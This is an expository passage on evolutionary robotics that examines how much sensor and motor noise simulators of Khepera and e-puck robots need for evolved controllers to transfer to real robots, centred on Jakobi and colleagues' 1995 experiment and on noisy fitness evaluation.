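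Light causes a similar problem. K-Team, which makes the Khepera, warned users of a later model that ambient light strongly affects its infrared sensors, whose ability to detect objects is completely different in full daylight and in total darkness. The company took its own measurements with a 35-watt white lamp at constant brightness. A laboratory that records its tables in the morning and tests its controllers in afternoon sun could find that many readings have shifted together. Adding new random noise at each time step does not reproduce such a lasting shift.

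A table of recorded readings includes the peculiarities of the individual robot. Sensors of the same type can respond differently because of small variations in their electronics, as Floreano illustrates with plots of two of the Khepera's sensors. A simulator that uses one formula for all eight sensors makes them identical unless somebody measures and adds the differences, whereas a table has separate readings for each sensor. But a controller can adapt to one particular robot and work less well on another of the same model.

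### Recordings from two robots

Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2012), in *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, used four of the eight infrared sensors on the e-puck, a robot 75 mm across. They recorded eight sets of sensor readings from two robots. At the start of every simulated trial, the simulator randomly assigned one of those sets to each of the four sensors, which discourages controllers from relying on an individual sensor.

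With this between-trial noise, a controller might have a sensitive left sensor in one trial and an insensitive one in another. Within each trial, the simulator also added noise at every step, as much to the sensor readings as the researchers had measured at each distance, and 5% to the wheel speeds. Each controller's fitness was its average over 40 trials, so it had to work with many combinations of sensor sensitivities.

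The robot drove through a maze, two metres square, with three T-junctions. On the way in, it passed two rows of lights. In each row, a light flashed on the left or right to indicate which way to turn at one of the next two junctions. The robot therefore had to remember two signals as well as avoid the walls. In 30 evolutionary runs, the network controlled the wheels directly. In another 30, it only chose between three ready-made behaviours: follow the wall, turn left and turn right.

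Duarte and colleagues tested the five best controllers of each type on a real e-puck, with 16 trials per controller. Controllers that chose between ready-made behaviours solved the maze in 98% of simulated trials and 95% of real ones. Controllers that drove the wheels directly were less successful in simulation, but their average success rate was no lower on the real robot.

| Controller driving the wheels directly | Solved in simulation | Solved on the robot |
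|---|---|---|
| B11 | 88% | 100% |
| B13 | 86% | 100% |
| B19 | 79% | 56% |
| B16 | 70% | 75% |
| B9 | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 79% | 81% |

With only 16 trials each, some of these differences could be chance. A controller that solves 88% of mazes would complete 16 in a row about one time in eight. The drop for B19 is harder to judge because its success count is 9 out of 16 (56%) in the results table but 11 in the text. If the controller's true success rate was 79%, it would score 11 or fewer nearly a quarter of the time, but 9 or fewer only about one time in thirty. The reported average of 81% fits the count of 9.

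Duarte and colleagues called the noise they added in simulation "conservative noise" and quoted Miglino and colleagues' claim about it. They did not define the term either, so their random assignment of sensor recordings may differ from what the 1995 experiments used. They also did not compare their results with runs that used less noise or a single set of recordings. Their results show that controllers evolved with recorded readings and measured noise can transfer well on a fairly difficult task, but not how much the noise contributed.

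### Tables or equations

A simulator can store measurements from the robot in a table or use an equation fitted to them. Fitting a smooth curve to many readings averages out much of their random error and gives a value for any distance. But if the curve has the wrong shape, the simulated readings will be consistently too high at some distances and too low at others. A table avoids this problem because it doesn't require a curve, but it keeps the errors of individual readings and has gaps between the recorded points.

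Equations also make some changes to the arena easier. Jakobi and colleagues chose a continuous model over a look-up table because it was more general in new environments and in situations they had not modelled, although it needed more computing. Moving a wall is equally easy with either method. To add a cylinder of another size, a researcher using tables has to record a new set of readings, but one using equations for distance and reflection can calculate them.

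A table of recorded readings was a reasonable choice for the Khepera in a plain arena. The walls were uniform, the sensors had a short range, and a few thousand robot positions covered most of the readings a controller would receive. The robot's small size also made it easy to repeat the recordings if the lighting or the walls changed. A larger robot, or one with a camera, would have too many possible views for a complete table.

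The two approaches also use noise differently. The main errors in a table are gaps, chance errors in single readings, and conditions that nobody recorded. Simulators built from equations err mainly because the fitted curve differs consistently from the real sensor. Random noise redrawn at every step can blur the jumps in a coarse table but cannot correct a consistent error. The best noise level may therefore differ between the two kinds of simulator, even for the same robot.

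## The Sussex test of zero, measured and doubled noise

Jakobi and colleagues built a simulator of the Khepera from equations and evolved controllers in it at three levels of noise: none, the level measured on the robot, and twice that level. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and judged how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. In both tasks, the match was best at the measured level. The missile and Lego experiments had only compared noise with no noise. With a third level, the Sussex group could also see whether noise above the measured level did harm.

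### Equations fitted to measurements

The simulator, which Meyer and colleagues call Khepsim, treated the arena as a continuous two-dimensional space. Jakobi's group chose by intuition, helped by some early trials, which features of the world to include. They included the distance from a sensor to the nearest object, for example, but not the object's height. They used elementary physics to write general equations with unknown constants for reflected infrared light, ambient light and wheel speed. Finally, they recorded what the robot's sensors and wheels did in known situations and fitted the constants to those recordings.

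The same experiments supplied the noise levels. A sensor's readings vary even when it stays at one distance from a wall, and their standard deviation is the measured noise for that situation. Researchers with a different robot can repeat the procedure, so it gives them a clearer target than a round figure such as 5% of the signal. However, Jakobi and colleagues did not publish the standard deviations, so readers cannot compare these noise levels with the percentages that other groups used.

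### Calculating one infrared reading

For each infrared sensor, the simulator traced ten imaginary rays, spread over an arc of 180 degrees, and found the distance at which each ray met an object. The reading was the sum over the ten rays of

cos α × (a/d² + b)

where α is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, d is the distance along the ray to the object, a = 3515.0 and b = −91.4. The cosine gives more weight to rays that point straight ahead. The term a/d² shrinks as the object gets further away, and the negative constant b brings the whole bracket down to zero at a certain distance, which limits the sensor's range.

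The paper gives no unit for d, but it is presumably the centimetre, because the bracket reaches zero at d = 6.2 and K-Team's *Khepera User Manual* (1999) plots the real sensor's response over distances of up to 60 mm.

Suppose a sensor points straight at a long wall 4 cm away and its rays are evenly spaced, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 degrees on either side. A ray at angle α then travels 4/cos α cm before it reaches the wall.

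| Angle of the two rays | Distance d (cm) | a/d² + b | Contribution of each ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4.06 | 121.7 | 119.8 |
| 30° | 4.62 | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| 50° | 6.22 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 70° | 11.70 | −65.7 | 0 |
| 90° | never meets the wall | – | 0 |

The reading is 2 × (119.8 + 63.5), or about 367. The table counts negative values as zero, on the assumption that a distant wall cannot reduce the light a sensor receives. If the simulator kept the negative values, the reading would be 321.

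The same calculation gives 113 at 5 cm and 1,005 at 3 cm. The real sensor's 10-bit reading cannot exceed 1,023, so the simulated reading climbs from about a tenth of the scale to nearly the top within 2 cm. Because the reading changes faster closer to the wall, an error of 25 units is equivalent to misjudging the distance by about 1 mm between 4 and 5 cm from the wall, but by only 0.4 mm between 3 and 4 cm.

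The simulator then added the noise. With zero noise, a simulated sensor at 4 cm would always read 367. If the measured standard deviation at that distance were 10, about two thirds of readings would fall between 357 and 377 with measured noise, and between 347 and 387 with doubled noise.

### Wheels, lamp and time steps

A real Khepera's motor controller constantly compares each wheel's actual speed with the target speed. It adjusts the power according to the present error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing, a method called proportional, integral and derivative (PID) control. According to the manual, a counter on each motor registers 12 pulses per millimetre of travel, so the Sussex group could record the robot's movements through its serial cable while it drove.

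Their simulator imitated this correction once every 100 milliseconds. It divided the difference between target and actual speed by 0.1 seconds to get the proportional term, and added up the last five proportional terms to get the integral term. It based the derivative term on the previous change in speed. It then multiplied each term by a constant and added the results to get the next change in speed. The constants that best reproduced the robot's movement were 3800, 800 and 100, the same values as in the Khepera's own controller. This match suggests that the model behaved much like the real mechanism.

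The simulator handled friction separately because a stationary wheel needs extra force to start turning. It compared the accumulated error with a randomly varying threshold. It treated each wheel's path during a time step as a circular arc. A real robot moves continuously between updates, and Jakobi and colleagues thought that noise might reduce some effects of the coarse time steps.

The model for the ambient light sensors was more elaborate. It represented a 60-watt desk lamp as five points of light, with the central one brightest, and checked which of them were visible from the sensor. It also traced light that reflected once off a wall to the sensor. It calculated the reading as 55 + 1/√A, where A is the total illumination. Brighter light therefore produces a lower reading, as on the real robot, where a sensor in the dark reads about 450. Direct illumination falls with the square of the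 distance, so when the whole lamp is visible and reflections are negligible, the simulated reading rises linearly with distance from the lamp.

### Two tasks and thirty evolutionary runs

In the first task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything. The square arena had 50 cm sides, was built from yellow-painted wood, and held four grey cardboard cylinders with a radius of 4 cm. Each trial started near the centre, at a random position and orientation. In the second task, the robot had to find the desk lamp at one end of an arena 110 cm long and 70 cm wide. It started from a fixed position at the other end, facing a random direction.

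The group ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, thirty runs in total. The noise was roughly normally distributed and acted on the sensors and motors, in line with the advice of Harvey and colleagues to include noise at all levels. The group raised or lowered all the noise sources together, so the results cannot show whether sensor noise or wheel noise mattered more. In the zero-noise runs, nothing varied at random within a trial, but trials still differed from one another because their starting conditions were random.

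Each run began with 64 random controllers arranged on a grid. A controller bred with one of its eight neighbours, and fitter neighbours were more likely to be chosen. The offspring replaced a member of the same neighbourhood, usually a less fit one. Local breeding slows the spread of a single successful design, which helps prevent the population from becoming alike too early. A run lasted 1,000 evaluations, each averaging the results of two trials of 20 simulated seconds.

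The runs were short, at a thousand evaluations each, or about 15 generations of 64 controllers. Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had used 30,000 evaluations in each simulated run the year before. The thirty Sussex runs took around 25 hours of computing in total, whereas the same trials on the robot would have taken two weeks without a break.

The controllers were neural networks with feedback connections and time delays. Evolution could change the weights and add or remove units, up to a limit of 30. Most networks used 10 to 12 units. Connection weights were whole numbers from −4 to 4, and all inputs were on a scale from −10 to 10. If each input was also a whole number and the 21 possible values divided the sensor's range evenly, one step covered about 49 units of the original reading. Small amounts of noise would then have changed an input only when the reading was near the boundary between two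 steps.

### Changes to the fitness function

For obstacle avoidance, Jakobi and colleagues modified the three-part formula that Floreano and Mondada had used on the real robot. They dropped the factor that rewarded distance from walls, because a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid objects anyway if it is to drive fast and straight. That left

F = V(1 − √D)

where V still measures wheel speed and D measures turning.

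They also changed D. In the original formula, a turn in either direction lowered the score. The Sussex version added up the differences between the two wheels over the whole trial, counting left turns as positive and right turns as negative, and used the size of the total. A robot that made ten left turns and ten right turns of the same size therefore lost nothing, while one that made twenty left turns lost a lot. This was meant to make the robot turn both ways around obstacles and drive straight in between.

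This pressure had limited success. Only two of the fifteen evolved obstacle avoiders turned both ways, one from the runs with measured noise and one from those with doubled noise. These two also scored highest for quality, with 8 out of 10 each. Eight others turned or looped in only one direction, and five followed the walls.

The fitness function for light seeking was simpler. It was one divided by the sum of the robot's squared distances from the lamp at every time step of the trial, so a robot scored best by getting close early and staying there. Jakobi and colleagues considered this the easier task because a robot that reacts slowly or takes a curved path still reaches the lamp eventually, whereas an obstacle avoider with short-range sensors must turn almost as soon as it detects something.

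### Scores for correspondence and quality

After evolution, the authors gave each controller two marks out of 10. The first was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, judged by how robust it was and how close it came to the ideal strategy. The second was for correspondence, or how similar its behaviour was in simulation and on the real Khepera. The means for each group of five runs follow.

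| Mean score out of 10 | Zero noise | Measured noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence, obstacle avoidance | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Correspondence, light seeking | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Quality, obstacle avoidance | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Quality, light seeking | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Measured noise came first in all four rows, but the correspondence scores varied widely within groups, from 4 to 8 with zero noise, 6 to 10 with measured noise, and 2 to 8 with doubled noise. The controller that scored 2 was a light seeker that worked in simulation but jittered from side to side on the robot. Every other controller scored at least 4. Jakobi and colleagues described correspondence as a matter of degree and reported no case in which the simulated and real behaviours were entirely different.

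A controller needed high scores for both correspondence and the quality of its strategy to do its job well on the real robot, since neither score measures that directly. One light seeker evolved with measured noise scored 10 for correspondence but only 5 for strategy. Only three of the thirty controllers scored at least 8 for both, two evolved with measured noise and one with doubled noise.

### How strong the evidence is

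Jakobi and colleagues did not report a significance test, but they published every individual score. The test results below are calculated from those scores.

With the two tasks pooled, the mean correspondence is 5.9 for zero noise, 7.9 for measured noise and 6.1 for doubled noise, with ten controllers in each group. To see how easily chance could produce such differences, we can regroup the scores within each task. The ten scores for zero and measured noise in one task can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, which gives 63,504 combinations for both tasks together. Of these, 960 (1.5%) produce a difference between the means at least as large as the real one, in either direction. For measured against doubled noise, the number is 1,410 (2.2%). A standard t-test on the pooled scores gives similar probabilities, 0.8% and 1.9%.

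The evidence depends on combining the tasks, because within a single task chance would produce differences as large as those observed 12% to 22% of the time. But the result does not depend on the jittering light seeker. If that controller had scored 6, like three of the other four in its group, the gap between measured and doubled noise would have narrowed from 1.8 to 1.4 points, but the scores would also have been less spread out, so the t-test would have given almost the same probability.

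The scoring is a larger source of uncertainty, because the authors awarded the marks themselves and do not report doing so blind to the noise level. If they expected measured noise to work best, they may have unintentionally marked those controllers generously. Taking one point off each of them would shrink the gaps to 1.0 and 0.8, which chance could easily explain. A significance test cannot detect this bias, because it takes the scores as given.

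The group had some of what they needed for a more objective comparison. They filmed the Khepera with a black-and-white disc on top and used image processing to find its position and heading in every frame. They published the resulting paths for six controllers, next to the simulated ones, but did not turn them into numbers. They thought an objective score might be possible, but that it was not clear what it should look like. Comparing fitness scores in simulation and on the robot would have been easier to reproduce. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, notes that Miglino, Lund and Nolfi compared fitness scores this way, and calls his own group's 1995 approach more subjective.

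By 1997, Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the controller reliably did its task on the real robot, and no longer required the robot to move as it had in simulation. He also pointed out that articles differed markedly on both the "right amount of noise" and what counted as a successful transfer.

### Why quality also peaked at the measured level

The evidence that measured noise also produced better controllers is weaker. Across both tasks, the average quality scores were 5.2 with zero noise, 6.4 with measured noise and 5.3 with doubled noise. The same t-test gives p-values of about 0.14 for the difference between measured and zero noise and 0.18 for the difference between measured and doubled noise. In light seeking, controllers evolved with measured noise scored only 0.4 points higher than those evolved with zero noise.

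Jakobi and colleagues explained the pattern by the small number of trials. With only two per evaluation, a controller could score well by luck. They found that without noise, evolution tended to favour brittle strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With doubled noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations, so selection was less reliable. The measured level seemed to balance these two problems.

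On this account, the best noise level for evolving good controllers depends on how many trials each evaluation contains. More trials average out the random variation but make runs longer, so a laboratory with time for them might evolve good controllers at a higher noise level. Jakobi and colleagues therefore thought it was probably a coincidence that quality and correspondence peaked at the same level. In a later survey with Meyer, Husbands and Harvey warned against giving too much credit to "lucky" controllers and noted that researchers often use multiple trials for that reason.

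### Noisier or less noisy on the robot

For each controller, the authors also noted how its behaviour changed on the real robot.

| Change on the real robot | Zero noise | Measured noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Similar or identical | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Less noisy | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Less responsive | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Looped more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Controllers from the zero-noise runs usually moved more erratically on the robot than in simulation, and those from the doubled-noise runs usually moved less erratically or reacted less. One would expect this if the real noise lay between the two levels. The notes are as subjective as the scores, but they show the direction of the mismatch as well as its size.

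The middle column suggests that the measured noise level was slightly too low. Six of the ten controllers were "a little noisier" on the robot, and none was less noisy. If the simulator had the right amount of noise, about as many controllers should have been less noisy on the robot as were noisier. The real robot was probably affected by disturbances that the measurements had missed, such as differences between its sensors or wheels that slipped in a turn. Behaviour might have matched best with somewhat more noise than the measured level, but less than double.

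The experiment tested only three noise levels, so it cannot locate the best one precisely. The scores would look much the same if correspondence peaked at 0.8 or 1.3 times the measured noise. They do show that the measured level was a good place to start, and that the simulator predicted the real robot's behaviour less well when the noise was removed or doubled.

Zero noise and doubled noise were about equally harmful. Their pooled means, 5.9 and 6.1, are too close to distinguish, and doubled noise did slightly better in one task and slightly worse in the other. These scores do not support the conclusion Grefenstette and colleagues drew from their missile simulations, that too much noise was safer than too little. They fit well with Meeden's summary that the two sets of experiments confirmed the intuitive expectation that a closer match between the simulator and real conditions is better.

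### Simple noise, identical sensors and the envelope

The simulated noise was crude except in its amount. Jakobi and colleagues used a simple bell-shaped distribution instead of modelling each sensor's detailed noise profile. They also used the same equation and constants for all eight infrared sensors, although K-Team warns that sensors can vary widely and plots the different responses of six sensors on one robot to the same wall.

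Controllers evolved with measured noise still transferred well. The authors took this as some support, which they called "inconclusive", for the idea that noise can blur the unavoidable errors of a simulator. It supports only a weak form of that idea, because correspondence was lower in the runs with doubled noise, the only ones with more noise than was measured. The experiment suggests that a realistic amount of noise can cover modest errors, but gives no reason to double it.

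The Sussex test also cannot rule out that extra noise would help with a less accurate simulator. Khepsim was accurate enough for most controllers to transfer recognizably even without noise, so it may have had few serious errors for extra noise to compensate for. Testing this would require several simulators of different accuracy, each run at several noise levels. If extra noise does compensate for errors, the best noise level should rise as the simulator gets worse.

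Jakobi and colleagues limited their conclusion to simple cases. They reported that controllers evolved in simulation could produce almost identical behaviour in reality, provided that the simulator was built with great care and contained appropriate noise. But they had already had difficulty simulating how the infrared and ambient light modes of the Khepera's sensors interfere with each other. The robot's proximity reading is the difference between two light measurements, one with the emitter on and one with it off, so both modes depend on the light already in the room. The group concluded from this difficulty that their approach would quickly become less practical as interactions between robot and surroundings grew more complex, and that evolution on real robots was still necessary for those cases, at least for the time being.

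## Why too little noise was exploited and too much did harm

In the Sussex experiment, controllers transferred less well to the robot when the simulator had no noise or twice the measured noise. Jakobi and colleagues explained this with two controllers that scored well in simulation for reasons that did not hold on the robot. One relied on every turn being exactly the same, and the other on the extra noise. High noise also made scores in the simulator less reliable, so selection more often kept the worse of two controllers.

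### A robot that always turned ninety degrees

In one of the obstacle-avoidance runs without noise, the best controller turned the simulated robot exactly ninety degrees every time, so four turns brought it back to its original heading. Without noise, the robot also reacted identically whenever it was in a similar situation, so it could circle the room indefinitely, and the controller scored well.

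The network did not react to objects on one side of the robot. This presumably did little harm in simulation, because the robot's regular route kept objects away from that side. The real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice. Its turns were slightly more or less than ninety degrees, so it could not settle into the same circuit and ended up hitting objects.

Suppose, for illustration, that each real turn has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Some errors cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of turns, reaching 10 degrees after one lap of four turns and 20 degrees after 16 turns. A robot that is 20 degrees off course and drives 30 cm ends up about 10 cm to one side, which is nearly twice its own width. A consistent error grows in proportion to the number of turns because nothing cancels. If every turn were 1 degree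 too large, the robot would be 16 degrees off after 16 turns.

A controller that corrects itself avoids this accumulation. If it uses the wall to halve its heading error before each new turn, then with the same 5-degree errors its typical heading error levels off at about 6 degrees. Jakobi made the general point in 1997 that strategies that constantly correct themselves cope better with differences between simulation and reality than those that carry out a movement without checking the result.

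Noise in the simulator would have made the ninety-degree turner drift there too. It would then have hit objects on its blind side and scored lower fitness than controllers that reacted on both sides. The difference would depend on the length of the trial. At an invented speed of 10 cm per second, a 20-second trial covers 2 metres, or six to seven sides of a 30 cm square. The typical heading error after six turns is only 12 degrees, so a short trial could miss collisions that happen when the real robot runs for several minutes.

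### Hit-or-miss strategies

Jakobi and colleagues called the brittle strategies that evolved without noise "hit or miss". Their success depended on where a trial started, because without noise the robot's starting position and heading determine its entire path. A controller can do very well from some starting positions because its path happens to avoid every obstacle, even if it couldn't handle the obstacles on other paths.

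Such a controller can win because each evaluation had only two trials. Suppose a brittle controller scores 0.9 from half of all starting positions and 0.1 from the other half, while a robust controller scores 0.75 from everywhere. The brittle controller's true average is 0.5, but in a quarter of its evaluations both starting positions suit it and it scores 0.9. If the population contains 20 such controllers, at least one will almost certainly outscore the robust one.

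Noise makes this kind of luck rarer. A small disturbance can push the robot off the one path that works, so a brittle strategy fails far more often than it succeeds. If noise reduced the share of good trials from a half to a tenth, the brittle controller would have two good trials in only one evaluation out of a hundred.

More trials also help. With eight trials per evaluation and no noise, the brittle controller needs at least seven good starts to beat 0.75, which happens about 3.5% of the time instead of 25%.

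### A light seeker that needed the noise

The light seeker evolved with doubled noise was the clearest example of a controller exploiting excess noise, and it scored only 2 for correspondence. In simulation, its behaviour was noisy but close to ideal. On the real robot, it jittered rapidly from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away from it into the rear wall.

The network used two light sensors, one on each side, and each controlled the wheel on the opposite side. This classic design comes from Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles. If the lamp is on the left, the left sensor drives the right wheel, and the robot turns left towards the lamp. When the robot faces the lamp, both sensors should be active, so both wheels drive it forward.

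In this controller, however, the lamp only just illuminated both sensors when the robot faced it. The network divided each input into bands, and this light was too weak to give a positive input from both sensors at once. With little noise, the robot therefore turned one way and then the other without driving forward. With doubled noise, both inputs occasionally rose out of the lowest band together, and the robot moved towards the lamp.

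Such a controller depends strongly on the amount of noise. Suppose, for illustration, that when the robot faces the lamp, each input is 2.5 standard deviations of the real noise below the threshold, and that the noise is normally distributed and independent for the two sensors. At the real noise level, each input crosses the threshold in 0.62% of time steps. Both cross together in 0.62% of 0.62% of steps, or about one in 26,000. A 20-second trial has 200 steps, so a joint crossing is expected about once in 130 trials.

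With doubled noise, the threshold is 1.25 standard deviations away. Each sensor then crosses it in 10.6% of steps, and both cross together in 1.1%, or about 2.2 times per trial. Doubling the noise makes a crossing by one sensor 17 times as likely. Because the two sensors' probabilities multiply, a joint crossing becomes 290 times as likely.

A robot would not move far in two forward steps of a tenth of a second each, so the actual controller's inputs were probably closer to the threshold. The same calculation with other invented distances gives the following results.

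| Distance to threshold, in real standard deviations | Joint crossings per trial, real noise | Joint crossings per trial, doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.008 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 10.3 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 19.0 |

At 1.5 standard deviations, the simulated robot would still move forward more than 11 times as often as the real one. At 1.0, the ratio falls to about 4, and the real robot might only be slow.

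This controller shows that excess noise can be exploited, but not how often it happens. Jakobi and colleagues described only this one case in detail, and the other nine controllers from the doubled-noise runs transferred better. Some of those may also have depended on the noise, but less heavily. Four of the five obstacle avoiders were less responsive on the robot, possibly because noise had helped push their sensor inputs over the threshold for turning.

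### Noise that is always there

A single noisy reading is unpredictable, but a controller can still rely on noise being present at a certain level. Jakobi later used this to explain why the extra noise in the 1995 simulator had failed to make controllers more robust. The noise was equally strong in every trial, so controllers could rely on that level of noise.

He recommended changing the simulator between trials instead. Each trial should still include sensor and motor noise, because the real robot has it, but the noise level should vary between trials, along with the other uncertain features. If half of the trials had measured noise and half had doubled noise, the jittering light seeker would do well in one half and badly in the other. A controller that drove forward without help from the noise would do well in both halves and have a higher average score.

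The same reasoning applies to details that the programmer has to invent. In Jakobi's example, the programmer knows only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A simulator could return 7 every time, or values spread over the whole range. Either choice gives controllers a regularity that the real sensor may lack. If the choice changes from trial to trial, controllers can rely only on the value being between 0 and 13.

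Jakobi also warned against too much variation. The variation has to be large enough to cover the differences between simulation and reality, but if it is too large, reliable controllers do not evolve at all. One reason is that variation between trials makes it harder to tell which controllers are better.

### Choosing the worse controller

Suppose controller A has a true fitness of 0.6 and controller B has a true fitness of 0.5, where true fitness is the average over a very large number of trials. An evaluation of two trials only estimates this average, and B wins if its estimate happens to be higher.

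If single-trial scores vary around a controller's true fitness with a standard deviation of σ, and each evaluation averages n trials, the difference between two controllers' scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). With σ = 0.1 and n = 2, this is 0.1. If controller A's true fitness is 0.1 higher than controller B's and the variation is normally distributed, B still scores higher about 16% of the time. With σ = 0.2, B scores higher about 31% of the time.

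| Trials per evaluation | B wins, σ = 0.1 | B wins, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 8% | 24% |
| 8 | 2% | 16% |

Doubling the standard deviation of the scores quadruples the number of trials needed for the same reliability, so eight trials at the higher level of variation are as reliable as two at the lower level. The thirty Sussex runs took about 25 hours with two trials per evaluation, so they would have taken about 100 hours with eight.

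Doubling the noise on the sensors and wheels does not necessarily double the variation in scores, because part of that variation comes from the random starting positions. If starting positions and measured noise each contributed a standard deviation of 0.1, the total would be 0.14, and doubling the noise would raise it to 0.22. Five trials would then be as reliable as two were before.

Misranking becomes more common as a population improves and its members become more alike. If A is better than B by only 0.02, then with σ = 0.1 and two trials each, B scores higher 42% of the time. Reducing that to 16% would take 50 trials per evaluation. Noisy scores can therefore allow large early improvements but make later refinement very slow.

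Noisy scores slow evolution down even when selection still favours better controllers on average. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg modelled this for tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Their model accurately predicted how much noise weakens selection and delays convergence on a simple test problem, where a string of bits is scored by the number of ones it contains.

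Suppose true fitness varies across the population with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in a single trial's score has standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed and each controller gets two trials, selection raises the parents' average true fitness by 82% as much as it would with exact scores when σ is 0.1, and by 58% as much when σ is 0.2. Some imprecision is acceptable, since genetic algorithms already choose parents partly at random to preserve variety. Anil Seth found that high noise sped up evolution in a homing task.

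### Lucky scores in simulated obstacle avoidance

The values of 0.1 and 0.2 are close to the variation that Di Mario, Navarro and Martinoli found in simulation (*Analysis of Fitness Noise in Particle Swarm Optimization*). They used the Khepera III, a later and larger model, and a fitness measure from 0 to 1 with the same three factors as Floreano and Mondada's. Four robots drove around a square arena with two-metre sides, which was either empty or contained 15 cylinders whose positions changed before every evaluation.

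They tested controllers 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.099 in the empty arena and 0.175 in the one with cylinders. Much of this variation probably came from the random positions of the robots and cylinders, so it does not measure the effect of sensor noise. The scores were also not normally distributed, so the percentages above are only approximate for real controllers.

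They used particle swarm optimization instead of a genetic algorithm. Each of 24 candidates moves through the space of possible network weights, drawn towards the best position it has found so far and the best one a neighbour has found. In the standard version, a position keeps its score permanently. In one run, a controller got a lucky score of 0.824 in the third iteration and remained the recorded best until iteration 34, although its scores varied widely in repeated tests.

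Di Mario and colleagues then added rare, large errors to two mathematical test functions. Errors that made bad solutions look good did more harm than equally large errors that made good solutions look bad. With a high level of normally distributed noise, increasing the number of candidates from 24 to 192 did not help.

In larger populations, the highest score also depends more on luck. Suppose 64 controllers all have a true fitness of 0.5 and each runs two trials. The highest score will average about 0.67 if σ is 0.1, and about 0.83 if σ is 0.2. A controller with a true fitness of 0.6 would usually score below the luckiest of them. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, warn that the highest scorer of a run typically owes its score to favourable conditions and does much worse in others. They recommend testing the best candidates again under new conditions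 before choosing one.

### Testing the survivors again

Researchers can also run extra trials only on controllers that have already scored well. Pugh, Martinoli and Zhang (2005), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Unsupervised Robotic Learning*, tested this on a simulated Khepera with 10% noise on its sensors and wheels. Their modified genetic algorithm re-evaluated the parents in every generation and kept each parent's lowest score so far, so a controller that had scored well once by luck soon lost its place among the parents.

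The modified algorithm produced better controllers than a standard genetic algorithm in all three settings tested: a robot alone in the arena, a robot sharing the arena with another that already avoided obstacles well, and two robots evolving together. It did so even though it ran for half as many iterations to keep the total number of evaluations equal. With a single robot, the standard algorithm sometimes reached a fitness of about 0.7 and sometimes only 0.3.

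Pugh and colleagues thought the standard algorithm might have done badly because its population became uniform too early, so the gain may not have come entirely from correcting lucky scores. They also pointed out that keeping the lowest score can eliminate a very good controller after one bad trial, for example if another robot boxes it into a corner.

Repeated evaluation can do harm in other cases. In the mathematical analysis in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024), simple search algorithms perform much better if they never re-evaluate a parent. Each re-evaluation can give a good parent an unfairly low score, and a worse offspring can then replace it. Keeping an undeserved high score does less damage in this analysis, because the algorithm can find a nearby solution that deserves the score.

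That condition may not hold for robot controllers. If a brittle controller scores 0.9 from two lucky starts, there may be no similar controller that scores 0.9 from every start. The false score could then block progress for a long time, as 0.824 did in the particle swarm. The two results therefore do not necessarily conflict.

### More trials or more controllers

When computing time is fixed, running more trials per controller means testing fewer controllers. In *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988) showed mathematically that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient, because the algorithm can examine more candidates. They supported this with a case study on aligning digital images.

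The best balance depends on the problem, and more trials are not always better, even when time is not short. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018), Qian, Bian and colleagues analysed an algorithm that keeps one solution and tries one altered copy at a time. On one noisy test problem, averaging more trials first reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial, making large problems feasible, but with still more trials the running time became exponential again.

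Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, measured the trade-off between too little and too much variation using neural networks that moved a simulated cart to keep two poles upright. The slope and friction of the ground and the starting position varied from trial to trial. Every run had the same total budget, and they tested the evolved controllers on 1,000 new sets of conditions.

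Controllers did best with 25 trials per evaluation when the conditions changed every generation or every 100 generations, and with 200 when the conditions stayed fixed for the whole run. Under fixed conditions, more than 200 trials made the controllers worse, and even the best runs produced less robust controllers than the runs with changing conditions.

Fixed conditions do make comparisons between controllers fairer. *Learning and evolution* notes that scores from random starting states are strongly biased by chance, because some controllers get easy states and others hard ones. In that 2023 study, controllers experienced random states but were judged on a fixed set, which separates effective controllers from lucky ones. However, controllers can exploit the regularity of a set that never changes.

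Pagliuca and Nolfi's approach avoids both problems. If all controllers in a generation face the same conditions, none gains from an easier test. If the conditions then change in later generations, controllers cannot specialize in one set. In Milano and colleagues' experiment, changing the conditions every 100 generations gave better results than changing them every generation. They thought this was because useful mutations need time under stable conditions to become established.

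### Which problems more trials can solve

More trials reduce misranking because they bring each score closer to the controller's true average in the simulator. They do not help when that average is misleading. Over a thousand trials, the ninety-degree turner would still score well without noise, because every turn would be exact, and the jittering light seeker would still score well with doubled noise. More accurate scores could make such exploits more likely to survive, because selection would favour them more consistently. Preventing them requires changing the simulator, for example by using realistic noise or varying the noise level between trials.

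Adding noise and running more trials per evaluation both work against hit-or-miss strategies. The absence of noise makes these strategies possible, but evolution selects them only when an evaluation has too few trials to include the starting positions from which they fail.

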